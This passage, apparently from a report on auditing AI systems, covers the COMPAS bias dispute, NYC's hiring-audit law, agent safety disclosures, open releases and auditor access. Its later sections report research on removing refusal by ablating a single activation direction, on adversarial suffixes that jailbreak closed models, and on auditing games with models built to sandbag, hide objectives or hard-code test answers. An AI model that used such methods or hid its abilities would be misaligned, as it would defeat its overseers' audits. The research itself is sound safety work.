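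The reporters asked the sheriff's office for two years of scores and received them for 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and searched the public court records for each person by name and date of birth. They then checked who had a new offence on record within two years. The table shows the main results. "Higher risk" means the program gave a medium or high score.

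| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the program was biased against Black defendants, because its mistakes harmed them more often. Northpointe replied, in a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), that the fourth row was the right test. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups.

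Both sets of figures were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why they tend to conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, S the share of those reoffenders whom the program flags, and V the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags p × S × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − V)/V wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives

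false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × S

Suppose that, among both Black and white defendants, 60% of the people a program flagged went on to reoffend, and the program flagged 60% of those who reoffended. With the reoffending rates in Broward County, it would still wrongly flag about 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. To make these error rates equal, at least one of the two 60% figures would have to differ between the groups. No imperfect program can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

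Seeing the formula would not have settled this argument, because the two sides disagreed about which standard an audit should use. It would have helped show which of the program's inputs, drawn from 137 questions, produced the difference, which ProPublica could not tell. ProPublica also could not observe crimes that never led to an arrest, so if the police arrest Black offenders more readily, the reoffending rates are inaccurate.

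ProPublica published its data and code, which let other people check the work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Matias Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had wrongly kept some reoffenders with less than two years of records. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, but it had little effect on the error rates in the second and third rows, so ProPublica's main finding still held. A hospital can rarely share patients' records so freely, and a private employer has no duty to give its hiring data to a journalist, which limits this kind of audit mostly to government customers.

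### A vendor pays for its own audit

An employer that selects one group much less often than another risks a discrimination claim. US regulators use a rough test called the four-fifths rule, which divides the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's. A ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but if it recommends only 38% of women, the ratio falls to 0.76, which does not.

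The company pymetrics sold a hiring tool based on computer games. Applicants played the games, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before using it. In 2020 it invited computer scientists at Northeastern University to check this claim and paid the university a little over $100,000.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the result. The researchers received the source code, documentation and data, and could question the staff. They checked whether the code carried out the fairness test, whether the models used race or sex as inputs, and whether mistakes or a dishonest employee could get a biased model past the safeguards. The tool passed, and the researchers recommended some improvements.

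Neither job applicants nor most customers could have tested any of this. But critics questioned the audit's independence. The company paid for it and helped define its questions, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. The researchers answered that they had secured the right to publish their findings, and that a company won't open its code to someone who only wants to embarrass it.

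The payment is probably less of a problem than the scope. A university team with the right to publish has a reputation to protect, and the paper explains its methods. But the audit only checked whether pymetrics did what it said it did, not whether performance in the games is related to performance in a job, or how the tool treated applicants with disabilities. The sociologist Mona Sloane argued in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021) that such narrow audits can make a product look more trustworthy than it has been shown to be. A reader who sees only "independently audited" in an advertisement can't tell what the auditor left out.

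### New York makes employers publish audits

New York City tried to make bias audits of automated hiring tools routine with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the group selected most often. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

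The law also leaves much to the auditor. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out certain periods of past data, as long as the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and its coverage of demographic groups among the law's practical difficulties. Their company sells software for these audits, which gives them direct experience of the law but also an interest in how cities write such laws.

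A larger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if it says its recruiters give other factors as much weight as the tool's score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to applicants from 13. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which, so the count shows how much the public can see rather than how many employers broke the law.

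The city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints. But applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

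The Comptroller's 17 cases are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. Still, sampling can't explain the gap between one and 17, because both counts cover the same companies. The gap suggests that a regulator's legal powers achieve little if its staff don't look beyond what employers choose to post.

### Agents for business

Companies also buy AI agents, which do tasks such as answering customers or updating sales records with little supervision. People who deal with these agents may be as unaware of the AI as the applicants in New York were. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 30 leading agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default.

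The first edition of this index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents at the end of 2024. Developers had released the code for 33 of them (49.3%), but only 7.5% of the agents had publicly reported external safety testing (the paper's text gives 9%, a difference of one agent). Universities had released the code for 16 of their 18 agents, while companies had done so for 17 of 49. Outsiders can test an agent if they have its code, so missing test reports matter most for company products whose code is also unreleased.

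The 2025 edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different selection criteria, so the two editions can't show a trend. Of its 30 agents, 13 are enterprise products, 12 are chat applications and five work mainly through a web browser or a device's screen. The table counts the agents with documented outside testing and the safety topics, out of eight per agent, on which the researchers found no public information.

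| | Enterprise (13) | Chat (12) | Browser (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented outside testing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety topics without public information | 69 of 104 (66%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The three agents with documented outside testing are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. None is an enterprise product, but this is weak evidence on its own, because three agents picked at random from the 30 would include no enterprise products about one time in six. Enterprise agents differ more clearly from chat agents in how much safety information is missing. Enterprise and browser agents are harder to rank, with 63% and 64% missing respectively, according to figures the index's researchers released in February 2026 in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

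These figures describe only what companies have published, and companies may have run tests they did not disclose. The researchers used only public information and comments from the developers, and ran no experiments. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the companies behind only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

The AI Agent Index's entry for Agentforce, Salesforce's business agent, lists "None found" for both outside testing and internal safety results. Yet Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) attests to a security test of Agentforce from October 2025, before the index's cutoff. The summary describes the test's scope but not its findings. HubSpot similarly discloses that a security firm tested its Breeze agents, but doesn't give the methods or results. A customer may be able to learn more under a confidentiality agreement, but the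 people the agent deals with can't.

Even a full security report would cover only part of what an auditor might want to know. Security testers look for ways to break into a system, not for how often an agent gives a customer the wrong refund. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. Certificates are useful to a buyer worried about leaks, but they don't measure the agent's mistakes.

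Testing the underlying model isn't enough either. Most enterprise agents run on a model from another company, and the customer adds its own instructions, data and tools. The customer can't inspect the model and may use the agent in ways the vendor didn't foresee. A mistake may come from the model, from anything the customer added, or from how they work together.

The customer is therefore in much the same position as Michigan Medicine. If the customer's agent keeps a full log, staff can check a random sample of its actions and calculate how often it got them wrong. The result might not apply to other companies' setups, just as the right alert threshold differed between hospitals. The contract would determine whether other customers could learn the result.

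## What can others reproduce from released code, weights and data?

Outsiders can study what a developer has published without an account, a contract or an invitation. But many "open" releases leave out the parts needed to rebuild the system.

### What each part allows

Inference code runs a finished model, and training code produces a new one. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Evaluation code gives the model test questions and scores its answers.

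| Released part | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Read how the system handles an input, and run it if the weights are available | Any output, without the weights |
| Weights | With inference code, rerun tests, inspect the internals and fine-tune the model | What the model learned from |
| Training code | Look for mistakes in the method, or train a model on other data | The original model, without the original data |
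| Training data | Search it for test questions, private details or copyrighted text | The model's behaviour, without the weights |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when an ability or a fault appeared | Which examples caused it, without the data |
| Evaluation code | Check how the developer calculated a score, or give another model the same test | The reported score, without the model and the test questions |

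Outsiders can't recreate a model from its code without the training data, because the weights depend on both. If two hospitals run the same training code on their own X-rays, they get two different models. Outsiders also can't determine what a model was trained on from its weights alone. If a tester gets a language model to recite a page of a novel, that suggests the page was in the training data, but the page may have been there even if the model fails to recite it.

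Data can also be hard to use without the code that selected and cleaned it. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that predicted deaths from the same intensive-care database. The reviewers tried to select the same patients from each paper's description, but for more than half of the studies, their sample size differed from the reported one by over 25%.

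People can find errors in published code by reading it, even if they never run it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that, in fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors.

### Google's breast-cancer study

In 2020 a Google Health team led by Scott Mayer McKinney reported in *Nature* that its AI system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms (breast X-rays) in some settings. The team did not release the code. It said the training code depended too much on Google's internal tools and hardware, and that the paper described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

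*Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) disputed the second claim by listing what the description left out. The system combined three neural networks, each with hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as how much the weights change at each step. Of the 16 settings in the critics' table that applied to these networks, the description omitted eight and left one unclear. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters the training images and can have a large effect on the result.

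The critics proposed a way around each obstacle. Even if nobody else could run the code, Google could publish it for people to read, with a small artificial dataset to show how the program processed images. If patients' privacy ruled out sharing the images, Google could release the model's predictions alongside the correct diagnoses. If it couldn't share any data publicly, trained independent investigators could check the analysis under controlled access.

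McKinney and six colleagues replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for the larger dataset, which was British, and that another group had already published results from it. They had no right to share the other dataset, which belonged to an American hospital system. They said that most of their code built on programs Google had already released, and that the rest mainly moved data around Google's computers and had little scientific value. They declined to release the model because regulators would probably treat it as a medical device, because an attacker might extract information about patients from the weights, and because medical technology has to make money.

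The reply makes a reasonable case for withholding the weights and the American images, but a much weaker one for withholding the code. Training code contains no patients' data and can't diagnose anyone, so the privacy and medical-device arguments don't apply to it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the unreleased code has scientific value until they see it. The suggestion about predictions and diagnoses was probably the easiest to follow, because a statistician could have recalculated the system's accuracy from them without seeing the images. Google answered it only with a general caution about sharing anything derived from patients.

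After the exchange, an outside team could get the British images, write its own code from the fuller description and train a similar system. If that system did worse, the team would not know whether the original result was wrong or its own code differed in an important way. Later evidence on Google's screening AI has come from studies that Google helped to run. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Google researchers and several British hospitals. Such studies can show whether a system works in new places, which matters more to patients than an exact rerun, but they don't give outsiders a system to test.

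Google's refusal was typical of the field. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that only 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) shared any code, even on request. The share was 15.8% among studies published between 2017 and 2023 and 19% among the other 200. Chance could easily explain this difference, which the review presents as an improvement over time.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, which helps researchers look for drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024. They had released the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 they published only pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer can't run. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website, but only for non-commercial work and at most ten times a day.

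The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli as saying that access was restricted to avoid compromising Isomorphic's own drug discovery. The AlphaFold 3 website would not predict how proteins bind to potential new drugs.

In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) objected that this made one of the paper's central claims impossible to test. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter. They accepted that a company may profit from its inventions, but thought that a paper that disclosed so little belonged on the company's website instead of in a scientific journal.

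*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, the journal argued that publishing companies' peer-reviewed research spreads knowledge and helps others verify it, and that its editors may decide whether a paper must include all its code. The first argument has some merit, since a company that can't publish without code may publish nothing. But it isn't a reason to withhold the code from reviewers, who work in confidence.

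After more than 500 people signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. The table shows what outsiders could do at each stage.

| Date | What was available | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Pseudocode, and a website with a daily limit and a restricted set of molecules | Test some predictions, or try to rebuild the system from the description |
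| November 2024 | Inference code under a non-commercial licence, and weights for academics on request | Run large tests, including on new molecules, and study the model's internals |
| June 2026 | Inference code that anyone may use, including companies; weights still on request | The same as before, though companies could now build on the code |

Google DeepMind has not released the training code for AlphaFold 3. According to the *AlphaFold 3* documentation, the company grants access to the weights at its "sole discretion", so it could in principle refuse a critic. It aims to answer requests within two to three business days.

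Outsiders could test AlphaFold 3 to some extent even through its website. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson used the website to enter the model's predictions in CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein structures. This kind of test can measure how accurate the predictions are, but it can't explain why they are right or wrong.

### Building AlphaFold again

Several groups started on their own versions without waiting for DeepMind. They had a precedent in OpenFold, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, whose training code DeepMind had also withheld. AlphaFold 2's public weights ran in OpenFold unchanged, so the team could check its program separately from its training, and it then trained new weights. On 90 test structures from a CASP contest, *OpenProteinSet* reports an average score of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, well within the margin of error. But the team used AlphaFold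 2's own weights to generate part of the training data, because generating it all from scratch cost too much. The result is good evidence that DeepMind's training method works as described, but it doesn't show that a team could have matched AlphaFold 2 without using DeepMind's model.

In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) describe Boltz-1, a model based on the published description of AlphaFold 3. They reordered some of the calculations, left out one type of input and trained a separate model to judge how reliable each prediction was. They report similar accuracy to AlphaFold 3 with about a quarter of the computing time for training, and they released the code, weights and data for anyone to use. Because of the changes, Boltz-1 can't confirm that DeepMind's exact method produces its reported results, but it does show that reaching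 similar accuracy didn't require anything only DeepMind had.

The OpenFold group tried to stay closer to AlphaFold 3 with OpenFold3, launched in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the project's executive committee, told Science News in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that some technical settings appear in neither the code nor the paper's supplement, and that some differences from AlphaFold 3 remain. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium added the training data, training code and evaluation scripts, so outsiders can rebuild OpenFold3, though still not AlphaFold 3.

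Researchers disagree on whether the copies are as good as AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* gave AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 the same number of attempts at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors attach to their targets, and AlphaFold 3 generally did best. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks the newer Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3. A 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, ranks Boltz-2 above AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies. The first study's direct comparison is the most convincing evidence of the three, but it doesn't cover Boltz-2, so it's still unclear whether Boltz-2, the best copy, matches AlphaFold 3.

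Running the original code and weights doesn't guarantee the original result. AlphaFold 3 produces five candidate structures for each random seed and ranks them by its own confidence score. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) kept the code, weights, inputs and seeds the same and changed only the chip. Switching between two generations of Google's chips changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions. This is probably because the best two candidates often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference can swap them. Such differences can also change a chatbot's next word.

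The effect on the scientific results was smaller. The top prediction switched between correct and incorrect in less than 4% of cases when the hardware changed, compared with about 10% when the seed changed. But the success rate on the whole benchmark still differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between types of hardware, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 13.3. Two laboratories could therefore publish noticeably different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Pazienza's experiment, which nobody could have done through DeepMind's website, also showed that running the main part of the network at higher numerical precision remedies the problem.

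### Open weights and fully open models

The benefit of having the training data is clearer with language models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is fully open. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released its weights, data, training code, evaluation code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, is open-weight, but Alibaba did not disclose its training data or release the base model it was built from.

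The updated Olmo 3.1 was about as capable as Qwen 3. It scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). Researchers could therefore study a fully open model that wasn't badly out of date. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, argues that fully open models must stay competitive to be viable, and can't just replicate what others released six to twelve months earlier.

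Undisclosed training data can invalidate an experiment. Many researchers use open-weight models to study reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Some found that meaningless rewards raised a model's score as much as real ones did. Ettinger and colleagues suggest one explanation is that the test questions were already in the model's training data, so almost any further training could bring out answers it had seen before. Researchers can suspect this from the weights alone, but it is hard to prove. Ai2 released the training data for its Olmo models, so researchers can search it for the test questions. It also released a set of practice problems from which it had removed overlaps with the earlier training data.

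Released checkpoints let outsiders study how a model changes during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, ranging from one billion tokens into training to the end of the main phase, at about four trillion, to find when the model's internal activity begins to predict activity in the left half of the human brain better than in the right. The researchers could have found this difference using the final weights alone, but they needed the checkpoints to see that it emerges as the model learns grammar. They knew of no better model below ten billion parameters with enough checkpoints for the study.

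Who can rebuild a model from a full release then depends on cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. This excludes the experiments that led to the final recipe, which somebody repeating the work wouldn't need. It also covers only one run, which can't show how much the result varies from run to run.

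A partial rebuild is more realistic. Ai2 published a sample of 150 billion tokens from the main training data. Training a model of the same size on this sample would cost roughly $53,000 at the original run's cost per token, and smaller models would be cheaper still. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Wiggers (2026) presents them in *Introducing Olmicro* as a modern successor to Pythia, a 2023 family of models that researchers have used to study how language models memorise text and acquire abilities. However, some behaviour appears only in larger models.

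The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, like Ai2's, is fully open. It has 16 billion parameters and was trained on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's. Rebuilding a model on different hardware tests the training recipe more strongly than rerunning it on the same machines, and releases like these let others attempt that.

### The argument over "open source"

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. AI developers have applied the term much more loosely. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many "open source" models were open-weight at best, and accused companies of open-washing, or claiming credit for openness while withholding what outsiders need to scrutinise a system.

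The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running it, under terms that allow any use. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and say where to get any of the data that is publicly available or for sale.

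Some free-software advocates objected that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The Initiative replied that a stricter rule would exclude systems trained on material that the developer can't legally share, such as medical records. Google could not have shared the American mammograms used in the breast-cancer study, so its system could never have qualified under the stricter rule. But no description of those mammograms would let anyone repeat the training. The definition is therefore a better guide to what people may do with a system than to whether they can reproduce it.

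Meta, which called its Llama models open source, said that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions don't fit today's models. Weights are indeed neither source code nor an ordinary compiled program, but Llama 3's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which the definition of open-source software would also not allow.

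The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides releases into three classes. An "open model" comes with its architecture, final weights and basic documentation. "Open tooling" adds the code for training, running and evaluating it. "Open science" adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints, among other things. These classes are more useful than the word "open" to someone who wants to reproduce a result, because they distinguish a model that others can rerun from one they can rebuild. Every part also needs a suitably open licence, so AlphaFold 3, whose weights are restricted, doesn't reach even the lowest class.

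### Safety research on open weights

Some safety research is possible only with the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction, a pattern across the activations, that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The finding explains why fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily, but it also gives anyone with a downloaded model another way to remove them. Researchers have also planted hidden goals in open models for other teams to find in audit experiments.

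It is harder to establish whether such findings apply to closed models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly. The researchers used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed models. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time and on GPT-4 about half the time, but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. One possible reason is that Vicuna, the main open model in the study, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and so resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's.

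By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones, so researchers can study abilities that were at the frontier fairly recently. But a closed product may differ in more than capability, with different training, extra filters and hidden reasoning. A mechanism that appears in 13 models from several developers will probably exist in some form in a closed model too. An exact failure rate is much less likely to carry over. Outsiders can test claims about a closed model's failure rate through an API, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can check for the mechanism.

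### AI agents that repeat research

Reproducing a paper also takes skilled labour, and AI agents can now do more of that work. CORE-Bench, introduced by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data, and must install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, the best agent in the original study succeeded 21% of the time. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% using the company's coding tool, Claude Code. The score rose to 95% when he corrected mistakes in the automatic grading.

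PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code itself and may not look at the original. It covers 20 machine-learning papers, which the benchmark's makers and the papers' authors broke down into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21% of the requirements on average. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers reached 41% after 48 hours of work. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 21% is weak evidence of what they can do at the end of 2026.

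The two benchmarks correspond to the two situations in the scientific cases. If Google had released code and data for its breast-cancer system, an agent could probably now rerun the analysis for a few dollars. Without them, an agent would have lacked the same settings as a human team. It could try many more combinations, but if it knew the published score, it might adjust the settings until its result matched. Researchers can reduce this risk by withholding the score until the agent has finished. Agents also can't supply the American mammograms or the $2.75 million of computing needed to rebuild Olmo 3 in full.

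## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

Anyone can look inside an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed one decides how much an auditor sees. Developers are reluctant to show much, because auditors might leak trade secrets or personal data. Whether this caution weakens audits depends on how much more auditors find with deeper access, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

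### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more, for five reasons:

1. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets often miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.
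2. Testers can't examine the parts of a system separately. Without the training data, for example, they can't check whether the model has already seen the test questions.
3. The results can mislead. They depend on which inputs the tester chose, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying flaw.
4. Testers can't get reliable explanations. When a language model explains its own answer, the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached the answer.
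5. The findings are of limited help in repairing the system. The developer can train the model on the examples it failed, but this may leave the cause in place.

The point about rare failures is the strongest. If one question in a billion triggers a backdoor, the pharmacist's 3,000 questions have about three chances in a million of finding it. The point about repairs is a weaker reason to give auditors deeper access, because the developer already has full access and can look for the cause itself. Some audits hardly need internal access. If the pharmacist keeps her questions secret, she can use the chatbot's replies alone to measure how often it recommends too high a dose.

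An auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test, so the extra access can't reduce the range of problems she can find. She might still find fewer if she spends her limited time on tools that don't work. Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not compare auditors with different levels of access, so evidence on how access affects audit results has to come from later experiments.

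### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high marks from the program that graded its answers, instead of doing what people wanted, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

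This fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams are too few to show much. If one team was going to fail and access made no difference, it would have been the API team a quarter of the time. Even with three teams on each side, chance would produce a perfect split one time in 20. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two helped.

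*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, which is detecting models that hide an ability during a test. Such hiding, called sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look too weak to be dangerous. A team of three or four people built five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three performed normally, but the builders gave them oddities meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

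The auditors had the weights from the start. For the first 160 person-hours they could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours with training allowed. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without training it | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
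| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. The rules rewarded extreme figures, so they were probably less certain than the table suggests.

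Black-box methods misled the auditors most. Cedar's builders had trained it to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The auditors recommended it as the only model fit for release. They also tried prompts that might bring out hidden abilities, but many of these raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as Cedar's.

Probes were more useful. A probe is a small model that reads another model's activations, in this case to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, which the builders had planted for that reason. The auditors couldn't tell the real signal from the false alarms and mostly ignored it.

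Training worked best. When the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test, its scores jumped, which revealed that it had been hiding its abilities. They ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Training also raised the scores of some harmless models, by 10 points in one case, so it is better at bringing out hidden abilities than at proving that a model was hiding them. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, who mainly needs to know what it can do.

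One team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The builders also trained the models to sandbag deliberately, which may make them harder to detect than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. In the trial game, which used simpler disguises, the auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, with no false alarms. Black-box methods therefore seem to work unless someone tries hard to defeat them.

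### Where black-box tools did as well or better

People can't play the same auditing game again once they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

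With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three tools that improved on this most were all black-box:

- text completion (58.0%), where the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format
- user sampling (53.2%), where the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversations it trained on
- prefilling (51.6%), where the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply.

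In each case, a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than chat.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more strongly not to confess. Over the whole collection, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. No tool of either kind helped much with the hardest models, where the best one beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 points.

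One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

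White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the scepticism in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model that describes activations in words. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Another white-box tool changed the models' activations to make them more honest. It cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

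AuditBench is better evidence of what a small agent did with internal access than of what that access can do, since a more capable agent might make better use of white-box evidence. The white-box tools also did not include fine-tuning, which had worked best in the sandbagging game, or a search of the training data. The "black-box" category here includes more access than most outsiders get, since ordinary chat products don't let users write the model's replies or send it raw text.

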